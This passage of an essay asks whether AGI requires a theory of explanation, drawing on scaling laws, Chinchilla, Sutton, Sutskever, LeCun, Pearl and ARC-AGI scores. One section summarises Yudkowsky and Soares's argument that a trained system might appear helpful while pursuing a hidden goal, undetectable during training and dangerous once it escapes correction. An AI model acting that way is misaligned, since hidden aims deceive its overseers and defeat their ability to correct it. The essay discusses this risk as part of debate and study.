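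His first example is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning by self-play added to the search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entrants who used their knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Computer vision researchers used to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but they have replaced those methods with neural networks that keep only a few general assumptions about images.

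He concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". This is discouraging for Deutsch, who wants to work out how people create explanations and then write that into a program. Deutsch can answer that the earlier researchers had bad theories of thinking, and that their failures don't tell us how a good theory would do. A follower of Popper could also object that inferring the next failure from the previous ones is induction, which Popper rejected. But someone deciding which research to fund would be reckless to ignore those failures.

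All four of Sutton's examples are also tasks that can be scored, for instance by whether a program wins the game or transcribes the sentence correctly. Deutsch's argument is about work that has no such test.

The two men are closer than they first appear, though. Sutton's complaint is about putting the contents of our minds into machines, such as our ideas of space, objects or other agents. He thinks these are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find such things. He wants agents that "can discover like we can". Deutsch wants the same, and a theory of how people create explanations would presumably yield a meta-method. They differ over whether researchers already have the methods they need. Sutton names search and learning as the two that seem to improve without limit as computing grows. Deutsch agrees that thinking involves a search, but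 says that nobody knows how people carry it out. Nothing in chess, Go, speech or vision settles that. (Sutton has since become a critic of LLMs, so his essay isn't an endorsement of them.)

### What ten times the parameters buys

Ten months after Sutton's essay, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave figures for how much an increase in computing should help, which Sutton had not done. The team, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions, on text they had not used in training.

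For models with plenty of text to learn from, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers at the start. Such a formula is called a scaling law. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls as N grows. A model with ten times the parameters has a loss about 16 per cent lower, because 10^−0.076 is about 0.84.

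For example, the formula gives a loss of about 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and about 2.38 for one with a billion. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 6 and 9 per cent for the right token. That may seem a small improvement for a tenfold increase in parameters, and further increases bring smaller improvements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain from each doubling of model size or data at only a few per cent. Under the formula, halving the loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters.

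The regularity impressed engineers. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and the amount of computing, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details hardly mattered within wide limits. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. The loss on books and Wikipedia also fell in step with the loss on web pages, the only text the models had trained on. A developer could train a few small, cheap models, draw a line through the results and forecast how well an expensive one would predict text.

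They did this without knowing why the laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the laws. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules, and hoped someone would find the deeper theory from which the scaling laws follow. Meanwhile, developers could use the formulas to plan larger models. This is a fair example of what the engineering-first camp means by theory following along the way, although the missing theory here is a mathematical one about networks and text.

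### How the scaling laws have changed since 2020

Part of the original advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

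They traced the error partly to Kaplan's team using the same timetable for adjusting the parameters in every run. Developers usually make these adjustments smaller and smaller as training goes on. A model stopped early had not yet reached the fine adjustments, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Most of the earlier models were also small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

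Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction by training a new model, Chinchilla. It used the same amount of computing as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

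Their formula also has a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing isn't fully predictable. More parameters shrink the second term and more text shrinks the third, but neither affects E. Kaplan and colleagues had also said that their trends must level off somewhere. They estimated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

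The two teams also reported very different exponents for computing, about 0.05 and about 0.15. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) attributes the gap to what each team measured, since the smaller exponent describes the whole loss and the larger one only the part above the floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that it also matters whether the count of computing includes the parameters that convert tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that got close to Kaplan's result by copying Kaplan's batch size and schedule. So the original measurements were sound for that set-up, and the mistake was extending them to others. Several other groups have confirmed that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla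 Scaling* (2024), though the best ratio seems to depend on the quality of the text.

Researchers are still correcting the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the Chinchilla version is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small relative to its training text. It treats size and text as separate contributions, but increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a further power. When they forecast the largest of their own runs from smaller ones, this change cut the average error from 5.2 per cent to 0.7. On a second collection of runs, the error fell only from 2.5 per cent to 2.3. At the scale of the biggest models, the two versions differ a hundredfold on the best ratio of text to parameters.

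*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) still ranks scaling laws among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. People disagree about whether scaling still works. Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, said "Scaling laws are broken now" in the Indian Express article *'Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans'*. She thinks transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, no longer gain from being made larger.

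Later figures from OpenAI count against her. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports the company's measurements of how well its models predict computer code they hadn't seen, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one internal model, and concludes that the gains from pre-training have not levelled off. The figures come from one company and cover only code. OpenAI also arranged them by date rather than model size, so better data or methods may account for some of the improvement. They are good evidence that prediction is still improving, but they don't show whether the formula of 2020 or 2022 still holds.

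Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper who now runs the AI company Anthropic, extends the claim to reinforcement learning, arguing that it improves with scale in the same way as text prediction. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he describes the Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis, which he has held since 2017. He says a few factors matter most, including raw computing, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training and an objective that can scale. He expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. That forecast goes well beyond what a scaling law can predict, and Amodei's company sells the technology, but the claim is definite and dated, so people will be able to check it.

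### Grown, not crafted

Some people accept that engineers can build an AGI without understanding it, and think engineers should stop for that reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown, not crafted. Engineers can train a network without knowing how it works inside, much as a farmer can grow a crop without knowing how the plant works.

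Turing's ignorant teacher was in the same position, which didn't alarm Turing. It alarms Yudkowsky and Soares, because training rewards a system for what it does and not for why. Suppose two systems give equally helpful answers throughout training, one because it aims to help and the other because helpful answers happened to bring about something else it aims at. Both get the same score, and nobody can yet tell them apart by examining the numbers inside them. This may not matter much as long as people can correct the system or switch it off. But if the system is more capable than its makers, Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a difference to be fatal to humanity, and they want an international halt to the development of such systems.

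Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on training being able to produce AGI, so they agree with the engineering-first camp about what is possible. They agree with Deutsch that understanding ought to come before building, but for a different reason. Deutsch worries about suffering and stunted creativity in the AGIs, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what an AGI would do to us. They also want different knowledge, namely what a trained system is aiming at, which a general account of how minds create explanations might not reveal.

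If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the lack of a theory doesn't protect anyone from AGI, which matters for forecasting. It would protect people if the theory were necessary, because then nobody would build an AGI by accident and developers could safely keep training LLMs without it. The phrase "grown, not crafted" doesn't settle which view is right. It accurately describes how engineers make LLMs, and Deutsch could accept it while maintaining that LLMs will never become minds.

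### Does a lower loss lead to explanations?

A scaling law forecasts how well a model will predict text. To use it to forecast AGI, we need some reason to think that better prediction brings the ability to create explanations. Kaplan and colleagues left open even the smaller question of whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful language tasks. They warned that a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes, much as smooth growth in the whole economy doesn't show which inventions contributed to it.

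There is now plenty of evidence on the smaller question. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and also did better on exams such as MMLU. But MMLU has an answer key, so this result, like Sutton's examples, concerns tasks whose right answers somebody had already written down.

Supporters of scaling argue more directly that some text is hard to predict without understanding its subject. Suppose the training text contains sunrise times for thousands of towns. A network could store each table separately, but if its parameters came to represent something like a tilted, turning globe, it could fill in all the tables with much less storage and do well on towns missing from the training text. A network without room to memorise everything would get a lower loss with the globe, so training would tend to push it towards that representation. Its calculation would then serve partly as an explanation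 of sunrise times, though no engineer had put it there.

The example shows how prediction could reward explanatory knowledge, but not that training finds such representations. A network that did find this one would only have recovered what astronomers knew long ago. Even a model that reached the floor in the Chinchilla formula, and so predicted human writing as well as anything could, would find no correct explanation of dark matter in that writing to predict.

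The engineering-first plan also includes reinforcement learning, which can reward answers that nobody has written. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman called betting against LLM scaling "quite misguided", citing an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture clever people had long failed to resolve. He also said that LLMs "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring a lot of judgement. Such tasks include choosing which problem to work on and noticing that a line of thought has gone wrong. Altman evidently expects scaling to close the gap, but no published scaling law measures it.

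### More computing still needed the transformer

Amodei's list of what matters most does not include the design of the network. Before 2017, most people building language models used LSTMs, which read a passage one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can draw directly on every earlier token in the passage for each new prediction. Kaplan and colleagues compared the two on the same text and found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage just as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less well, presumably because the summary had lost information that the transformer could still look up.

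Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much computing the transformer saved. They trained small LSTMs and small transformers and compared the computing each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much for a fairly easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one, so the gap widened as the models improved. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing that developers used in 2023, they estimated that moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the computing required by a factor of about 350, and that Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of all the savings the team could account for. There were also dozens of smaller refinements, but those the team tested cut the computing required by less than a factor of 10 altogether.

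The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long and the exact factors deserve little trust. Still, the general result counts against the view that computing alone produced the progress. A company that had kept enlarging LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much computing to reach the same loss.

The transformer is less awkward for Sutton because it fits his description of the ideas that last, which are general and make good use of computing. Its advantage was modest in small models and grew with scale, so researchers without much computing could easily have missed it. Its inventors were trying to improve machine translation and judged their design by whether the translations got better, which didn't require a theory of knowledge. If the remaining inventions are like this one, engineers can expect to find them in the same way,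 and Deutsch's prerequisite is unnecessary.

Nobody knows whether the remaining inventions are like this one, or how many there are. The scaling laws can't help, because each describes an existing kind of network. An engineer who extended the scaling curve for LSTMs in 2016 would have forecast steady progress, with no sign that a much better design was about to appear. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was among the first to show what scale could do, now thinks the field has returned to "the age of research again, just with big computers". The news site Transformer, which quotes him in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. It also found researchers who had left the leading AI companies because they believe human minds have something fundamental that no amount of text and computing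 will reproduce in a transformer.

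## The view that the missing ideas are technical

Sutskever wants a new idea, but he doesn't expect it to come from philosophers. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said the most fundamental problem with today's models is that they generalise much worse than people. He thought human learning was evidence of "some machine learning principle" that the field isn't yet using. Several other prominent researchers also think current methods lack something essential and look for it in computer science, but they disagree about what it is.

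Sutskever asked Patel to compare two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the 100-hour student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the 10,000-hour student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can collect and generate extra ones. This would help explain why a model can pass very hard tests and yet introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

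On this view, scaling up gives the 10,000-hour student still more practice. But The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) includes Sutskever's clarification, posted soon after the interview, that current methods will keep improving without stalling, though "something important" will still be missing.

Sutskever suspects that people learn faster than AI models because they have a better way of learning, and not only because evolution gave them a head start. He accepts that evolution gave us a head start in seeing and moving, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. I find this suggestive but not conclusive, because evolution could have given children general ideas about objects, quantities and goals that later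 help with algebra.

Sutskever discussed one possible improvement, the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a network learns nothing until a grader scores its finished answer. With a value function, it could learn from a dead end as soon as it recognised one. But he thinks this would only make training more efficient, so it can't be the missing principle. He told Patel he has opinions about what the principle is but can't discuss them freely.

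*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Sutskever for predicting machines that learn like people within five to twenty years without saying how to build them. The criticism is fair. According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, Nvidia has since invested $5 billion in his company, Safe Superintelligence, but outsiders still don't know the design of the system it is working on.

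### Learning that continues after training

Sutskever also told Patel that a human isn't an AGI, if the term means something that can already do everything. People lack most knowledge and make up for it by learning as they go. He would like to build something like a very able 15-year-old who could learn any job. Hassabis also lists continual learning among the innovations that AGI may need.

An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the parameters. The same is true of larger models, so adding parameters doesn't solve the problem. Developers work around it by saving notes for the model to reread.

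They can't simply keep training the network on each new thing, because the changes that fit the new material tend to spoil what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 a DeepMind team that included Hassabis published a partial remedy, elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each parameter matters to that task. While the network learns task B, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

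L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ*_i is the value of parameter i after task A, F_i is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps parameters that are important for task A near their old values and lets those it hardly uses change freely. The team's network learned a series of Atari games with much less forgetting, though it did worse than separate networks trained on one game each. The method drew on evidence that brains protect connections important to old skills. It is the kind of idea Hassabis looks for, but he still lists continual learning as a gap, so it evidently didn't solve the problem.

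Sutton wants to abolish the separate training phase. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that LLMs learn from examples of what a person did in a given situation, and that ordinary life doesn't supply such examples. Animals, he said, learn by trying something and seeing what happens. He also said that LLMs have no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing for them to say.

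Patel objected that models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem to have the goal of solving problems, and asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and add experience. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning, because a machine can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. He conceded that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into it, a pattern he described in "The Bitter Lesson".

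His alternative is an agent with four parts:

- The policy chooses what to do in the current situation.
- The value function estimates how well things are going.
- Perception works out what the current situation is.
- The transition model predicts what will happen after each possible action.

Sutton trains the value function by temporal difference learning, a method he developed in the 1980s. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent, captures a piece, and then raises its estimate to 70. The rise of 20 points rewards the capture before the game ends. The program also moves its estimate for the earlier position part of the way towards the new one, perhaps from 50 to 52. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, so the agent isn't limited to the small amount of information in its rewards. Turing had worried about this limit in teaching by punishment.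 Sutton and two colleagues set out twelve steps towards such an agent in the Alberta Plan of 2022.

An agent needs to apply what it learns in one situation to others, and Sutton admitted to Patel that in his own field, too, "we don't have any methods that are good at that". Gradient descent, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the problems in training, but nothing in the rule favours a solution that also works elsewhere. When one does, Sutton credits the researchers who kept adjusting the design. He and Sutskever have therefore identified the same problem, and neither has published a way to solve it.

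Sutton and Deutsch disagree sharply about where to look for the missing ideas. Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top. Deutsch thinks the essential ability is one that even apes lack.

### Learning from video

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Sutton that text isn't enough. After Meta turned towards LLMs, he left and started a company to pursue his own approach. He wants machines to acquire a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, and he would begin by having them watch video.

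Part of LeCun's argument is about the quantity of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. Much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, so bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns. LeCun replies that a learner needs repetition to find patterns. But people who are blind from birth also come to understand the world well, so such a large quantity of visual data can't be essential.

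LeCun has also argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, this probability is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Patel gave Sutton a counterexample to the second assumption when he said that a model working on a mathematics problem will often write that its approach was wrong and start again.

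LeCun's proposal for learning from video is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If a network has to predict the next second of a film of a car on a tree-lined road, and the loss function compares pixels, the network has to predict the movement of every leaf, which is impossible. In a JEPA, one network, called an encoder, converts each part of the film into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for a missing part. Training compares the lists instead of the pixels, so the encoder can leave out details about the leaves and keep information about the car. The encoder could also produce the same list for every film, which would make the predictions perfect but the lists useless, so designers have to add something to prevent this.

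In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move a cup, the system tests many possible sequences of movements by predicting a list of numbers that represents the scene after each one. It picks the sequence whose list is closest to the list for a picture of the goal, makes the first movement, and then plans again. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. This is useful evidence that a world model learned mostly by watching can guide action, but the system's range of abilities is still far narrower than a child's.

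### Why correlations don't reveal causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has an argument that applies to video as much as to text. Watching what happens, however long one does it, doesn't by itself show what would happen if one intervened. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and half take a drug:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
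| Severe cases | 200 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| All cases | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Someone who takes the drug is less likely to recover. But suppose doctors graded the cases before treatment and gave the drug mainly to the severe ones. The drug then raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups, and it only looks harmful because sicker patients took it. Pearl writes do(drug) for the act of giving everyone the drug. To find the recovery rate under that policy, we weight each group by its share of all patients:

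P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same calculation without the drug gives 0.60, so the drug helps.

Now suppose doctors gave out the drug at random and graded the cases a week later, after the drug had made many of them severe. Then the bottom row is the right comparison, and the drug lowers the recovery rate by 14 percentage points. The table is identical in both stories. Data from a million more patients would make the percentages more precise, but we still couldn't tell from them which story is true.

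In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl arranges such questions on a ladder of causation. The bottom rung covers association, such as how likely recovery is among people who took the drug. The middle rung covers intervention, or what would happen if we gave people the drug. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions open. If half the patients recover with the drug and half without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of them and prevent the other half from recovering.

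Pearl wants machines to have causal models, which he draws as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. He also devised the do-calculus, three rules for working out from a diagram whether and how observations can answer a question about an intervention. Other researchers, one of them his student, proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that if the rules can't turn the question into one about observations, no other method can without further assumptions.

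In 2018 Pearl dismissed the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. But his mathematics applies to a learner that has only observational data, so it doesn't quite show that LLMs are limited to learning associations. An LLM is also trained on reports of experiments and people's explanations of why things happen, so it can pick up causal claims that people have already worked out. A system trained by reinforcement learning acts and sees the results, which is a form of intervention. The mathematics does show that causal knowledge requires either an intervention or an assumption that didn't come from the observations, a conclusion that followers of Popper would welcome.

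### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system starts with. Simplifying his formula, each task contributes

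generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the total. If two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five games and the other after five hundred, the quicker one is more intelligent by this measure, though their skill is equal. A developer can get skill at almost any fixed task by adding enough training data, but the data makes the denominator larger. This is why Chollet doesn't think scale alone is enough. In 2024 he described systems such as GPT-4o as memorising millions of patterns, which works well until they meet something new, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*.

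The definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that a test built on the definition may measure skill at one class of puzzles instead of general intelligence.

Chollet proposes combining neural networks with program search. The network suggests which short programs might fit a few examples, and a search tries them out. He and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to work on this. They also run the ARC Prize, a competition based on the test Chollet published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles show coloured squares on a grid. In one puzzle, each example has a "before" grid with green outlines on a black background and an "after" grid in which some black squares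 have turned yellow. The solver gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after". The rule is to fill every region that green completely encloses, so an outline with a gap stays empty. Most people see this quickly without being told. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising the answers to old ones shouldn't help.

The scores at first supported Chollet. The winner of a 2020 competition reached 20 per cent by program search. Developers then scaled up LLMs more than 10,000-fold, but by early 2024 the best score was only about 34 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. Later that year a competition team reached 55.5 per cent. In December, OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning, reached 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing. A change in training had improved results on these puzzles far more than scaling up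 text prediction had.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules. The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that commercial systems did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle and a system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scoring 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle. The best entries worked in loops, proposing an answer, checking it and trying again. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90 per cent on both versions of ARC-AGI, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

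Program search without any neural network has also had some success. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a score of 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That is far below the best LLMs, but the computing cost only $0.000035 per puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with games. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

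The scoring rewards efficiency, in keeping with Chollet's definition. At launch, the standard for each game was the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions for a level and an AI needs 20, the AI scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. An AI gets no extra credit for beating the person. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed most levels or that it used too many actions to solve them.

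The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the first scores, all below 1 per cent. It also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a special set-up written by people, scored 97.1 per cent on a game those people knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the set-up had therefore supplied most of the intelligence.

Scores then rose very quickly:

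| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Official |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

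OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by the 7.8 per cent. The official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, threw away the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI enabled one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises older material instead of cutting it off. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out set-ups made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

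*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the ARC Prize Foundation tested the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, though the two models had used different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, which is still a very large rise.

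Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter at the setting for no extra reasoning, but only 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. So on these games, keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than reasoning for longer did. This supports Hassabis's claim that memory is a weak point, but it also shows that engineers can fix some memory problems by changing settings.

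ARC Prize had wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, although the median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Astra's approach also looks a lot like conjecture and criticism on a small scale. ARC Prize found that it wrote itself compact symbolic notes about the rules of each game. When another harness let it run code, it built a program for the maze in tu93, added rules for combat and patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

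According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in the spring that a rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize now calls Astra's results meaningful progress, but it doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation next. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have raised its standard in response to the results, since it said at the launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. Its earlier page *ARC-AGI* had also named open-ended innovation and discovery as something only humans could do.

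The score also counts the actions Astra took in each game but not its vast earlier training, which Chollet's formula would put in the denominator. Leaving out that training is reasonable only if the games are so new that it gives little direct help. Sutskever told Patel that companies, probably without meaning to, design training tasks with well-known tests in mind, and outsiders can't tell how far that happened with Astra.

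Still, the result is evidence against the view that models of this kind couldn't learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. Either that ability required no missing essential idea, or OpenAI found the idea through ordinary engineering. The result does less to weaken Deutsch's argument, because the designers of every game had decided in advance what counts as winning.

### Where a technical idea becomes a philosophical one

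Hume asked what we mean when we call one thing the cause of another. One of his answers was that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Philosophers worked on that answer for two centuries, and Pearl turned claims of this form into something a program can calculate. Chollet likewise had to decide what intelligence is before he could design puzzles to test for it.

Sutton's programme also contains a theory of knowledge. He told Patel that an agent's knowledge consists of statements about its stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and that the agent can test them against the stream. This is close to the instrumentalism that Deutsch rejects. A claim about nuclear reactions in the Sun's core has consequences for people's sensations, but it isn't about them. If Deutsch is right about explanation, Sutton has chosen a mistaken epistemology, which better engineering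 can't correct.

So Deutsch can say that these researchers are already doing philosophy, sometimes without noticing, but that their ideas leave out the step he cares about. The do-calculus works on a causal diagram, but somebody first has to guess the diagram. Chollet's formula scores a learner that has found a rule, but it doesn't explain how the learner found it.

The researchers can reasonably reply that philosophical questions have become partly technical once someone had a use for the answer. Pearl came to causation from the practical problem of making computers reason under uncertainty, and he made progress by proving theorems without waiting for philosophers to agree. Astra did well on Chollet's games although people still dispute his definition of intelligence. The question of how to guess new explanations could also become partly technical, and if it does, engineers may have a working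 method before anyone can say why it works.

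## Whether learning from data can produce new explanations

In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch recalls that before 2000 he had looked at calendars thousands of times, and the year had always started with "19". He wasn't surprised when it changed to "20", and he expected the next year starting with "19" to be 17,000 years away, an interval nobody had ever lived through. He argues that if people learned by assuming that the future will be like the past, he should have expected "19" again, but he expected "20" because he knew how calendars work.

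The calendar example raises Hume's problem and also the question of where the right theory comes from. The answer affects whether training on existing text could produce an explanation that nobody has thought of.

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical account of learning from data. For two rival hypotheses, it is:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses, H₁, "the year always starts with 19", and H₂, "the year goes up by one every 1 January", and begins by thinking H₁ nine times as probable as H₂. On every day before 2000, both hypotheses give "19" a probability of 1, so the odds stay at nine to one however often the learner checks the calendar. On 1 January 2000, the year starts with "20", which has a probability of 0 under H₁, so the learner drops H₁, but too late to have predicted the change.

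The learner has a bigger problem if none of the hypotheses it considers is true. In 1793 the French revolutionary government replaced the calendar with one that counted years from the founding of the republic. A learner who considers only H₁ and H₂ gives such a restart a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. If the restart happened, it would refute both hypotheses, and applying Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The learner can reserve some probability for "something else", but that label gives no specific predictions, so somebody still has to think of the restart. Deutsch argued more generally in his 2019 essay that Bayesian updating can fine-tune guesses or choose among them but can't generate new ones.

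The calendar example also leaves out half of the evidence, because a real calendar shows all four digits. H₁ does not predict the last two. If the learner treats all hundred possibilities for them as equally likely under H₁, every New Year on which the count goes up by one multiplies the odds in favour of H₂ by 100. Three New Years change the odds from nine to one against counting to about 110,000 to one in favour. The learner will then expect "20" in 2000 without ever having seen it. So the example refutes crude extrapolation, but not every method of learning from data.

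Deutsch still has an answer. Let H₃ be "the year goes up by one, but returns to 1900 after 1999". Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have done something like this. H₃ and H₂ agree about every date in the twentieth century, so the learner could not use any calendar from that century to choose between them.

### What Deutsch has against Bayesianism

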